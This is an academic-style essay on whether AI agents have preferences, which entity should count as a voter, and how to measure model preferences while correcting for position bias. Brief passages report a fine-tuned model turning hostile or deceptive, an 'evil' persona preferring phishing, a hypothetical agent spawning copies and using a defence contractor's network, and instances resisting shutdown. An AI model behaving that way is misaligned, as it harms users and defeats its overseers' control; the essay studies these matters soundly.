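Representationalists think that to have a desire, one must have an internal state that represents what one wants. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, internal states must meet three conditions. They must be about something, so that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must cause behaviour. And they must largely fit common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

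Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to the characters of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character is a program that uses a language model. It has a written backstory and keeps its observations in a file called a memory stream. The program retrieves important memories and prompts the model to draw general conclusions from them and to write a plan for the day.

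One character's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into the plan. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the desire is a sentence in the character's files. The sentence has a clear meaning, it changes what the character does, and the resulting behavior fits common sense. They conclude that these agents meet Fodor's conditions and think in English.

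The sentence "You desire a party" in a character's file feeds into the character's plans and affects which new observations get its attention. On this account, a desire is whatever has these effects, so the same sentence written on a fridge door, which does nothing by itself, doesn't create one. The thermostat's dial arguably stands for 20 degrees and helps to cause heating, but the thermostat has no beliefs about how to get warm and can't try the window when the boiler breaks. It fails Fodor's last condition, and the coin fails all three.

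Functionalists likewise identify desires by the role they play, but they disagree over how to specify that role. If it is defined by common sense, language agents are good candidates for having desires, because engineers designed their files to work the way people ordinarily expect desires to work. If it is defined by the detailed science of human cognition, language agents may not qualify. Critics call this stricter standard chauvinistic because it could also exclude intelligent aliens.

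The twelve agents' files are unlikely to contain the sentence "You desire job A", so a representationalist would have to look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an example in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

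A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains the information, but the model might not use it. So researchers edit that activity to represent a different board and check whether the model's moves change to match. The same method could work for preferences. An experimenter would look for a pattern that tracks how good each job is for the agent, edit it to represent a higher value for B, and see whether B moves up the ballot.

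But B could also move up because the pattern represents how much the *user* would like each job. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how to tell such states apart by listing the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions and checking which set the internal state performs. A desire for B should make the agent work towards B, while a belief that the user likes B should do so only if the agent wants to please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. Instability remains a problem because it is doubtful that a state counts as a desire if it guides behaviour under one prompt but not the next.

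Representational accounts most naturally give an agent separate wants, without ranking them. The Smallville character wanted to plan a party, but the sentence stating that want didn't rank the party against anything else. To rank its options, an agent needs either internal states that represent comparisons or a common scale, such as a quantity for each job whose size determines which job it picks.

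### Wanting as feeling

On the hedonic theory of desire, an agent desires something if and only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when that thing seems to be true. The coin and the thermostat presumably feel nothing, so they desire nothing. If AI systems can't be conscious, the theory implies that no language model has ever had a desire, even if it can make elaborate plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it conceivable that someone could act purely out of duty, wanting to do what is right but taking no pleasure in it. They also argue that if aliens arrived on Earth, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires without being sure whether they were conscious. If so, desire can exist without feeling. A hedonic theorist can reply that we would know only that the aliens *pursue* things, and that pursuing something isn't yet wanting it in the sense that matters for their welfare.

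The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. In a well-known example by Warren Quinn, a man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, although he has no interest in hearing it. It would be odd to say that his life goes better with each radio he turns on, or that this disposition should give him a vote on whether radios are turned on.

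Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might depend only on how the disposition arises. On this view, an agent is attracted if it acts because it has reasoned towards one of its basic goals, but not if it acts from compulsion or rote habit. That would rightly exclude an agent that names the first job out of habit, but it seems too broad in other cases. A chess program also works out which moves lead to checkmate, and few people would say that checkmate appeals to it.

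Another way to allow that machines can have preferences is to define pleasure without reference to feeling. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder treats pleasure as a representation that one's desires are, on balance, being satisfied more than before. A language agent could have such representations, perhaps with a small change to its design. But this definition explains pleasure in terms of desire, so a hedonic theorist, who explains desire in terms of pleasure, can't adopt it without circularity.

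Pleasure comes in degrees, so an agent that would feel some amount of pleasure about each job could rank all the jobs by it. A ballot can't show that a ranking comes from pleasure, because an agent without feelings could submit the same ballot.

### Quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a vocabulary that leaves these questions open. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour can be interpreted as desiring it. Congdon (2025) quotes the definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Chalmers takes this condition from interpretationism, but interpretationists offer it as a theory of what desire is, while he uses it only to define "quasi-desire".

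"The agent quasi-prefers A" is a claim about behaviour that philosophers with very different theories can accept. The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether the preference is also a real one, whether it involves any feeling and whether anyone has a reason to satisfy it. It doesn't mean that the preference is fake or half real.

Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-desires. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has a quasi-desire to cover the floor. A thermostat probably has one to keep the room at 20 degrees, unless the rules of interpretation exclude it. So a majority of quasi-preferences might help a company predict which job its agents will take up, but it doesn't yet have the standing of a vote among colleagues.

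Congdon objects that the vocabulary of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires applies too easily to be useful, because it would fit ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, equally well. He also points out that instructing a model to play a villain instantly reverses its quasi-beliefs. In his view, anything a single prompt can reverse is a prediction tied to its context rather than a psychological state. Chalmers answers worries about instability by arguing that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, even if inconsistency rules out others. Finding out whether preferences among jobs belong to that core requires experiments.

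*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further than Chalmers and defends dropping the prefix in some cases. People ordinarily talk about what chatbots know and want. The paper treats this as a reason to attribute metaphysically undemanding mental states to them, including beliefs and desires, unless further evidence defeats it. It recommends more caution about consciousness. The argument seems reasonable for "the agent wants to fix the bug", which helps people predict what happens next. It supports "the agent prefers A to B to C" much less, because people don't ordinarily attribute complete rankings to chatbots.

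### Role play and missing intentions

Some sceptics doubt that an AI agent's behaviour is its own in the sense that having a preference requires. Shanahan (2024) freely calls AI systems "agents" but notes that the technical term doesn't imply agency in the fullest sense. He is one of the main proponents of the idea that a chatbot is playing a role. An actor playing Hamlet says he wants revenge but doesn't actually want it. Similarly, when a language model writes that it would love to do job A, it may be producing what a helpful assistant would write at that point in the conversation.

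Shanahan and two colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with a game of twenty questions. The model is supposed to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it until the user gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. A ballot's ranking of jobs could likewise form only as the model writes it down.

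People also make up some of their preferences when asked, so this doesn't by itself disqualify the ballot. But a person who has just decided that she prefers the fish will usually order it, and will be annoyed if the waiter brings the lamb. A ranking that changes with every new reply would have no such consequences. The comparison with actors is also somewhat weaker when agents carry out tasks, because an agent playing a keen programmer really does write the program, while an actor playing Hamlet doesn't kill anyone.

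If an AI agent has desires, they might belong to the character rather than to the model that plays it. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against the view that such characters are merely projections in the user's mind. If they are right, role play would be a reason to ask whose preference the ballot records, but it wouldn't show that nobody has one.

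The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye raise a different objection, that language models lack the intentions required for meaning. On a view that goes back to Paul Grice, people mean something by their words only if they intend to communicate something to an audience. A parrot that squawks "A over B over C" has no such intention, so it hasn't reported a ranking. If a language model has no such intention either, its ballot isn't a report of anything, whether sincere or strategic.

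Whether the model has such intentions depends on which theory of mind is right. An interpretationist would count the Marion Starlight case as evidence that it does, while someone who thinks intentions require consciousness would not accept any amount of such behaviour as sufficient. The two can agree on everything the model does and still disagree about whether it has intentions, so more transcripts won't settle the question.

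The objection also gives more reason to doubt that an agent's ballot means anything than to doubt that the agent has preferences. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French. The sentences may not mean anything when she says them, but she still has beliefs and desires. Similarly, an agent could want job A even if the words on its ballot mean nothing. A sceptic would have a stronger case against the agent's preferences if it had no intentions at all, including intentions to act, because an agent that never intends anything doesn't choose in the ordinary sense. But that claim is hard to reconcile with agents that write a plan, follow it for hours and revise it when a test fails.

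### From wanting A to ranking A, B and C

Even if the case for desires succeeds and the ten instances of model X want job A, that doesn't give us a ranking, because they could want another job more. If they want A most, they could still prefer B to C, prefer C to B, be indifferent between them, or have no view about them at all.

A request for a full ranking hides this, because the agent has to put something in second place. In the invented ballots, all ten instances wrote B, which put B ahead of C by 12 Borda points to 3. If they had no view and happened to write C instead, C would be ahead by 13 to 2, and B's 11 to 1 pairwise win over C would become an 11 to 1 defeat. A would still win. But if A turned out to be impossible, the company would choose the runner-up based on ten second places that reflected no preference.

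Philosophers have a test for whether an agent that won't choose between two options, B and C, is indifferent or has no view. They improve B slightly, for instance by making it an hour shorter, and offer the choice again. An indifferent agent should now choose B, because something better than B must also be better than anything exactly as good as B. If the agent still won't choose, it probably never ranked B and C as equal. A forced choice, in which the agent must pick one of the two, can't distinguish indifference from having no view.

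Plurality voting uses only an agent's first choice, so an agent that wants A most and has no preferences among the other options can vote sincerely. The Borda count requires a full ranking of the options, and each account of preference requires different evidence that an agent has one.

| Account | Evidence that would satisfy it | When it gives an ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of choice | The agent picks consistently from every pair and from all three jobs, on a description of the options that holds when the list changes | When no choice breaks the weak axiom |
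| Total comparative evaluation | The agent weighs what matters to it about the jobs, and its verdict changes when those facts change | When it has an overall view on every pair and the views fit together |
| Interpretationism | Attributing a preference predicts behaviour in new situations better than a simpler explanation, such as a habit | When its behaviour would be hard to explain without a full ranking |
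| Representational and functional accounts | An internal state represents the job, steers plans and actions towards it, and changes them when researchers edit it | When the states represent comparisons or share a common scale |
| Hedonic theory | Good reason to think that the agent is conscious and would feel pleasure about the job | When it would feel comparable amounts of pleasure about all three |
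| Quasi-desire | Behaviour that is interpretable as wanting the job, whatever lies behind it | When its behaviour is interpretable as following a full ranking |

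## Which entity is the voter

If each instance is a voter, the twelve agents cast twelve ballots and A wins by a wide margin. If each model is a voter, there are only three ballots. X ranks A over B over C, Y ranks B over C over A, and Z ranks C over A over B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 votes to 1, so there is a majority cycle and no majority winner. The other two rules produce a three-way tie, with each job getting one vote under plurality and 3 points under the Borda count.

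Nobody changed a ballot. The two counts differ only in the list of voters, which every profile needs and no voting rule supplies.

Elections among people rarely raise the question of which entity is the voter, because a person's body, memory and character nearly always stay together. In an AI system, engineers can copy or replace the weights, the hardware, the conversation and the character separately. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six existing ways to think of an AI's self: the weights, the instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, and a model together with the system around it. Congdon thinks it is fruitless to look for the physical location of whatever we talk to. That may be fair if one only wants to chat, but to hold a vote one must know how many voters there are.

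### The model

The ten instances of X probably vote alike because they share weights, which is the argument for counting the model as one voter. That voter would exist for as long as someone keeps the weights, and would become two voters if someone trained a copy further.

Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out in *Where is the Mind?* A model is an abstract function that might never be run. Unlike an instance, it doesn't change during a conversation. Its behavior also varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

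The last reason matters most for voting. Model X may rank A first for this company and C first for another company with a different prompt. A person who behaves differently at work and at home remembers both places, but two instances of X normally know nothing about each other. If model X is the voter, the ten ballots are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of what it would answer across all its conversations.

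### The instance

If each machine counted as a voter, the number of voters would change whenever the operator rerouted traffic. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, and a single processor handles many conversations at once.

Instances therefore have to be counted by conversation, wherever the computing happens. Philosophers call an instance counted this way a virtual instance. It is a natural voter because it reads the list of jobs and produces the ballot. It begins and ends with the conversation. If someone copies a conversation halfway through and continues both copies, there are two instances with a shared past.

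The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts even that long. Each step is processed separately, and he thinks only the transcript links one step to the next. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each with the previous doctor's notes. Keeling and Street reply that the comparison fails when the same model handles both steps. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, it would be much more plausible that the first doctor's mental life had continued.

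Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how language models work. When a model processes a token, it computes and stores numbers that describe the token in its context, then uses them to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, so the model draws on far more than the words of the transcript.

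Some of the information the links carry resembles an intention. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote one ending in "rabbit". A pattern representing "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude had generated any of the second line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

So an instance could in principle settle on job A while reading the prompt and keep that choice until it fills in the ballot, though it may not. The rabbit plan lasted for one line of verse, and in the game of twenty questions the model never settled on an object. A ranking of jobs could be like either case.

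### The conversation thread

Some services switch models mid-conversation, for example to hand a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. Suppose an agent discusses the three jobs while running on model X, and the software then passes the conversation to model Y, which writes the ballot. If instances are the voters, the ballot was written by a different voter from the one that discussed the jobs.

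Chalmers avoids this result by counting threads. A thread is a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before, so the agent above is a single thread. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he looks for an entity that meets five conditions. It should actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have apparent beliefs and desires that match the ones we attribute to it, and be a single unified system. Machines don't persist through the conversation, and neither do instances if the model changes. Threads do, but a thread is spread over several machines and possibly several models.

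Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that changes models contains a succession of minds. When a conversation switches from model X to model Y, Y can't use the numbers that X stored, because they only work with X's weights. Y has to read the transcript from the beginning and compute its own. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", Y might end the line with "habit" instead of the "rabbit" that X had planned. Moving the conversation to another server with the same model is much less disruptive, because rereading the transcript there reproduces nearly the same numbers.

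When model Y takes over a conversation from model X, whether X's preference carries over to the vote depends on how much of it is in the transcript. If X has already written that A is best because it is quickest, Y can read both the choice and the reason, and may well stick to them. A leaning that X never put into words is lost. One can test this by letting X discuss the jobs without naming a favourite, then giving the conversation to Y and asking for a ballot. If Y returns its usual "B over C over A", the conversation contained no ranking of its own.

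### The character

If a ballot reads "I'd rather do job A", the most obvious candidate for the "I" is the character that the model presents. Keeling and Street argue that characters can have minds because they are "real patterns", a term from Daniel Dennett. A pattern is real in this sense if it describes the data more efficiently than a list of every detail. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider travels across the grid. Following the glider is a far easier way to predict what happens than tracking every cell. Likewise, it is easier to predict a conversation by asking what the character wants than by calculating everything that the model and the user's brain will do.

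Keeling and Street argue that the character arises between the user and one or more models, as each side anticipates the other, rather than inside the model. On their view, it can therefore survive a change of model.

Keeling and Street also show how demanding the test is with a case in which Roberta and Callum play Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard. Attributing desires to the queen predicts the game quite well, but a simpler account does better, with two minds (the players) instead of four (the players and their characters). Keeling and Street reject the parallel explanations for chatbots, on which the only mind is the user's or the model's. Someone who wants to give a character a vote would have to show that these explanations also fail for the ballots. That would be hard if the prompt describes a character who loves quick jobs, because the person who wrote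 the prompt would then explain the ranking at least as well as the character does.

*Where is the Mind?* looks for characters inside the model. It starts from the persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it again to suppress the trait, and take the difference between its activity in the two cases. Adding activity in that direction strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

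The vectors help to explain a result from Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while versions trained on secure code gave none. The training had apparently moved the model towards a general "evil" character, because that was easier than learning only to write insecure code.

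Preferences also seem to change with the character. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much it likes a task. When the model acts as its usual assistant, activity along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When it adopts the evil character, activity along the same direction is high for phishing. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a sign that the preference belongs to the current character and that the model has no separate preference underneath. If that holds up, a question about what a model prefers needs to specify which character is answering.

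They propose two ways of counting minds. On the instance-persona view, a mind is a stretch of one conversation in which one persona is active, so a new mind begins when the persona changes. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, so every instance of X that acts as the usual assistant belongs to the same mind. Ten such instances then count as one voter, and the majority cycle returns.

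Personas can distinguish one mind from another only if they persist. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had drifted from its assistant persona to a character claiming to be conscious. They shifted the model's stored activity for its own earlier turns about 15% toward the assistant persona, without changing the transcript. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. So stored activity carries the persona forward, at least in this model and conversation.

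Continuity of memory is a problem for the instance-persona view. After an iron rod went through the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, his acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage". But he still had his memories, and most people would count him as one person who changed. An instance that changes persona also keeps access to everything stored earlier in the conversation, so it would be odd to give it a second vote for changing its personality.

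The model-persona view has the opposite problem, because nothing connects the instances it groups together. Two instances of X can be told contradictory things, and each can believe what it was told without noticing the conflict. *This Is So Claude!* objects that being able to switch on the same disposition repeatedly doesn't make the results one lasting subject. That seems right, since a drug that made everyone who took it cheerful and patient wouldn't turn them into one person.

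The view also requires personas to have boundaries, because otherwise there would be no fact about how many a model has. The evidence for boundaries is thin. One study of 275 prompted roles in three fairly small models found that relatively few directions account for most of the differences between roles (4 directions for 70% of the variation in one model, 19 in another). This shows that the space of characters is simple, but it could still be continuous, without boundaries between characters. A model can also play a part, such as Charles Darwin, without leaving its usual persona. So telling three of the ten instances to act as cautious auditors might change their ballots without creating a new voter.

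### A group with one goal

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it can be to tell how many AI actors are involved in an event. A user lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and works with a cluster of small Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Claudes could be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The Qwens might be separate agents or mere appendages.

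They answer that the law must sort AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, because a penalty can deter an agent only if it gets in the way of something the agent is trying to achieve. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two. But if both are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty carries on, so the law must treat them as one and punish both.

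By this standard, the original Claude and its seventeen copies are one agent if they all pursue the same goal. Models from different companies could also be part of a single agent. An agent splits when its members' goals diverge.

This account is persuasive about whom to punish, but less so about who should vote. Twins who want exactly the same result get two votes because each will live her own life under the winner. Shared goals would reduce the number of voters only if having a goal were the only reason for having a vote.

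If the twelve agents all want to serve the company and form one group, there is a single voter with three different ballots, and someone would have to combine them to find out what the group prefers. More likely, the agents share a goal but disagree about which job serves it best, in which case their ballots express judgements about how to achieve that goal.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", because they don't expect courts to find the boundaries between agents by inspecting software. People would own each A-corp and AI agents would run it. Only agents with its digital certificate could spend its money. The agents in charge would have good reason to share the certificate only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste the money. Each A-corp should therefore come to act like a single agent. This is a prediction about incentives, and nobody has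 tried an A-corp yet. The scheme would at least produce a public list of A-corps, though anyone allowed to register them could register many.

### When coherence is a condition of entry

Several of these proposals use coherent preferences to decide where one voter ends and another begins. Under these proposals, we learn nothing new by finding that the voters have coherent preferences, because an entity without them would not be counted as a voter.

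Suppose an instance picks A over B, then B over C, then C over A. If we count the instance as one voter, no ranking fits all three choices. But if we counted the part of the conversation with the first two answers as one voter and the part with the last answer as another, neither voter would contradict itself. If we counted every answer as a separate voter, every voter would have consistent preferences.

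Merging agents into one voter whenever their ballots agree also makes every voter consistent by construction. In the example, this gives the same three voters as counting by model. But if one instance of X had returned "B over A over C" by chance, there would be four.

Interpretationists have a partial defence, because they attribute preferences only where doing so helps to predict behaviour. Positing a voter that exists for only one answer doesn't help to predict anything, so they can reject the most extreme divisions of the system. But an entity must still be somewhat coherent to count as a voter.

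Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, treats consistency over time as part of having preferences that matter. That is plausible, since we'd hardly know how to respect a wish that reversed every minute. But he distinguishes individuals by the roles they fill for users. One model that serves as a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred individuals, even if it runs on a single cluster of processors. Consistent goals are one of several features that help an individual qualify as a mind, and an individual can lack them.

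The general remedy is to use one set of evidence to identify the voters and another to test whether they have preference orderings. A researcher can draw the voters' boundaries from the model's internal activity, or from its behaviour on matters unrelated to the jobs, and only then ask about A, B and C. If the voters turn out to have orderings, that is a real finding, because the method did not guarantee it. Persona vectors are promising here, but Beckmann and Butlin define a persona partly by its coherent values, so the researcher would have to leave preferences about the jobs out of the definition.

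### Choosing the unit

A company that wants to know who its voters are could proceed like this:

1. Decide what the ballots report. The remaining steps are for an agent's own preferences, since nobody needs a theory of AI minds to count principals' wishes or judgements.
2. State why these preferences should count, and look for the entity to which that reason applies. If the reason is that the agents have to do the work, the voter should be whatever does the work.
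3. List the candidate voters, and which agents belong to each, before collecting any ballots.
4. Find out what the ranking depends on by changing one thing at a time. Give the same model a different conversation, hand the same conversation to a different model, and shift the persona while keeping both the same.
5. Check that the candidate lasts from the moment it reads the options until the result takes effect.
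6. Ask for the rankings, and count them under every candidate that is still standing.

If step 4 shows that the ranking changes only with the weights, then the weights cause the ranking, but they needn't be the voter. Identical twins may like the same food because of their genes, but we don't conclude that the genes should vote. Step 2 comes before step 4 because finding the cause of a ranking doesn't by itself identify the voter.

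The clearest sign that the unit is too large is that one supposed voter gives different rankings at the same time, from the same information, more often than random draws can explain. The unit may be too small if the supposed voters have no preference about which of them succeeds. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all the instances of a model share a goal, ending one conversation doesn't defeat that goal, because the others can still pursue it. So an instance that resists being stopped only when no copy will take over its task is behaving like part of a larger unit. The unit is wrong altogether if the number of voters changes when the operator buys new servers or when somebody sees who is winning.

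For the twelve agents, the tests could well conflict. The ranking might depend entirely on the weights, which favours counting three voters, while the instances do the work, which favours counting twelve. There is no agreed way to resolve such a conflict, so if the tests do conflict, the company should report both that A wins by instance and that no job has a majority by model.

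## How to ask an AI agent what it prefers

Once the company has decided who its voters are, it needs more than a single ballot to learn what they prefer. If an instance of model X returns "A over B over C", the ranking may partly depend on the order in which the prompt listed the jobs, the letters used to label them, or the kinds of answer the prompt allowed. Researchers usually show a model two options at a time and have it pick one, then swap the order and ask again. They repeat this many times and use the picks to estimate a score for each option.

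### Writing the question

The descriptions of the jobs should differ only in ways that matter to the company. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 language models choices between tasks or questions and found that the models prefer well-written questions. An agent might therefore pick job A because its description is better written. An agent's choice can also depend on who the work is for. *Social Priors* (2026) presents each task in several versions that differ only in who benefits, such as a user who needs the result or nobody.

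The options' labels can also bias the answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that when GPT-4o had no clear favourite it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". In that paper's prompts the first option is always "Option A", so swapping the options also swaps their letters. But in the company's prompts, job A keeps its letter wherever it appears in the list, so reordering the jobs can't distinguish a habit of answering "A" from a preference for job A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives the options random identifiers, shows every pair in both orders and rewords the question several times. The company should at least relabel its jobs between runs.

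### Pairs, rankings or ratings

A forced-choice test that shows each pair of jobs in both orders needs six prompts for three jobs and 90 for ten. A full ranking needs only one prompt, but that prompt can list ten jobs in more than 3.6 million orders, too many to try.

Rankings also hide cyclic preferences, which is a worse drawback for research. An agent that would pick A over B, B over C and C over A in separate conversations can't express this in a ranking, because a ranking is always transitive. A ranking therefore can't show whether the agent had an ordering before it was asked for one.

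Ratings allow ties, and they avoid effects from the order of the jobs, since the agent can score each job in a separate conversation. However, separate scores can hide differences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), models' scores for pairs of cover letters clustered around neutral when the models rated each letter separately but spread out when they compared the two directly. Pairwise comparisons seem best for testing whether a preference exists, and the company can then check whether the ranking on the ballot agrees with those comparisons.

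An experimenter can measure how often a model picks A by sampling many answers and counting. Mazeika and colleagues sampled ten per prompt. The experimenter can also read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at the start of the answer, as *Social Priors* does, which needs only one run per prompt and has no sampling noise. But if the model reasons before answering, most of the randomness is in the reasoning, so the experimenter has to sample whole answers.

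Comparing only the probabilities of the letters A and B can also hide a refusal. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a word that begins a refusal, 8% to A and 2% to B. The comparison would show a four-to-one preference for A, even though the model would decline to answer about 90% of the time.

### Correcting for position

The Bradley-Terry model turns picks into a positive strength for each option. The probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains. An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four.

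The arithmetic is easier in log-odds. The odds of picking A over B are the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance of picking A has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10, and an even chance has log-odds of 0. If *s* is the natural logarithm of an option's strength, the log-odds of picking A over B are *s*(A) − *s*(B). These *s* values are fitted utilities, numbers whose differences predict how often the model picks one option over another.

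Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for correcting the judgements of language models, include a term *b* for position. It is positive if the model favours whatever comes first:

- If A comes first, the log-odds of picking A are *s*(A) − *s*(B) + *b*.
- If B comes first, the log-odds of picking A are *s*(A) − *s*(B) − *b*.

In an invented example, model X picks A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0. Averaging them cancels *b* and gives the fitted difference between A and B, 1.10, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 75%. *b* is half the gap between the two log-odds, which is also 1.10.

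Position therefore affects model X's answer as much as everything it has read about the two jobs. If it liked two jobs equally, it would choose the first one listed 75% of the time. It still shows some sign of preferring A, since B doesn't get a majority in either order. But the preference is so weak that listing B first cancels it completely. If all ten instances received a list with A at the top, about nine would choose A, and half of the log-odds in A's favor would come from its position.

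Leaving out the position term makes a model look less sensitive to the options than it is, as *OSCAR* (2026) points out. The simple average of 90% and 50% is 70%, which is lower than the 75% estimated with the term. In the extreme case, a model that always picks the first option scores 50% on every pair, so it appears indifferent whatever it would otherwise have preferred.

The 75% also depends on the formula. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) corrects for position by keeping only the comparisons that come out the same way in both orders. Model X's rates are consistent with A winning 50% of comparisons regardless of order, B winning 10% regardless of order, and whichever job comes first winning the other 40%. Excluding that 40%, A wins 50 out of every 60 comparisons, or 83%. All three methods put A ahead, but by different margins.

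Two rates can't show whether the formula is right, because two unknowns can always fit them. Testing all three pairs in both orders gives six rates for three unknowns (two differences in utility and *b*), so the results could contradict the formula. More answers also make the corrected rate more precise. If A wins nine of ten answers in one order and five of ten in the other, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 47% to 91%, which doesn't rule out indifference. With a hundred answers in each order and the same rates, it runs from 67% to 81%.

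Cai and colleagues prove that one can often calculate *b* even when each pair appears in only one order. For example, if the options always appear in alphabetical order, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, minus those of A over C, equal *b*. This assumes that the agent's preferences fit on a single scale. If they don't, the calculated *b* will include inconsistency in the preferences as well as the position effect, so it is safer to show every pair in both orders.

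Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias more charitably. They suggest that a model with no preference must still answer, and that it expresses indifference by always picking A. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes fitted utilities much better at predicting choices not used in the fitting. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging removes the effect of position whatever its cause. The small-improvement test for indifference would be more informative, because an agent with a strong habit would still name the first job even if B were made, say, an hour shorter.

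### Experiments with older models

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment based on real ballots. In an earlier study, 180 students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B the same instructions and collected 180 ballots from each model in each setting. The voters used four kinds of ballot, on which they approved any number of projects, approved exactly five, ranked five, or divided ten points among projects.

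The researchers compared the resulting project rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of projects, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau across the four kinds of ballot was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 often gave out more than its ten points.

When the list was reversed, LLaMA-2's collective ranking changed so much that its rank correlation (tau) with the original was −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but when the projects kept their places and only their ID numbers were reversed, some of its lowest-ranked projects rose towards the top. Neither model simply favoured projects at the top of the list, so a single position term would not have corrected these ballots. The only remedy would have been to shuffle the projects and numbers many times. The students all saw the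 same order, so nobody knows how much these changes would have affected their votes.

The researchers also added personas based on what each student had said about districts and types of project. GPT-4's tau with the students' collective ranking rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Unlike renumbering, a persona ought to change the vote. A model told that it strongly prefers transport should vote for transport, and it then acts as a delegate for the student whose answers went into the prompt. But GPT-4 voted for its assigned district and interests more than the students themselves did.

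Khan and colleagues tested how much a survey's format affects the values a model appears to hold. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries among human respondents.

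The cover letters came in pairs with the same content but opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For letters that differed in long-term or short-term orientation, asking the model for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the paper's measure. Changing the model's role, such as from hiring manager to career coach, had an effect of 0.37, and switching between comparisons and separate ratings had an effect of only 0.05. For letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy, no change had an effect above 0.11. So format doesn't always matter, and it may have mattered here partly because a model has little reason to prefer one version of the same letter to another.

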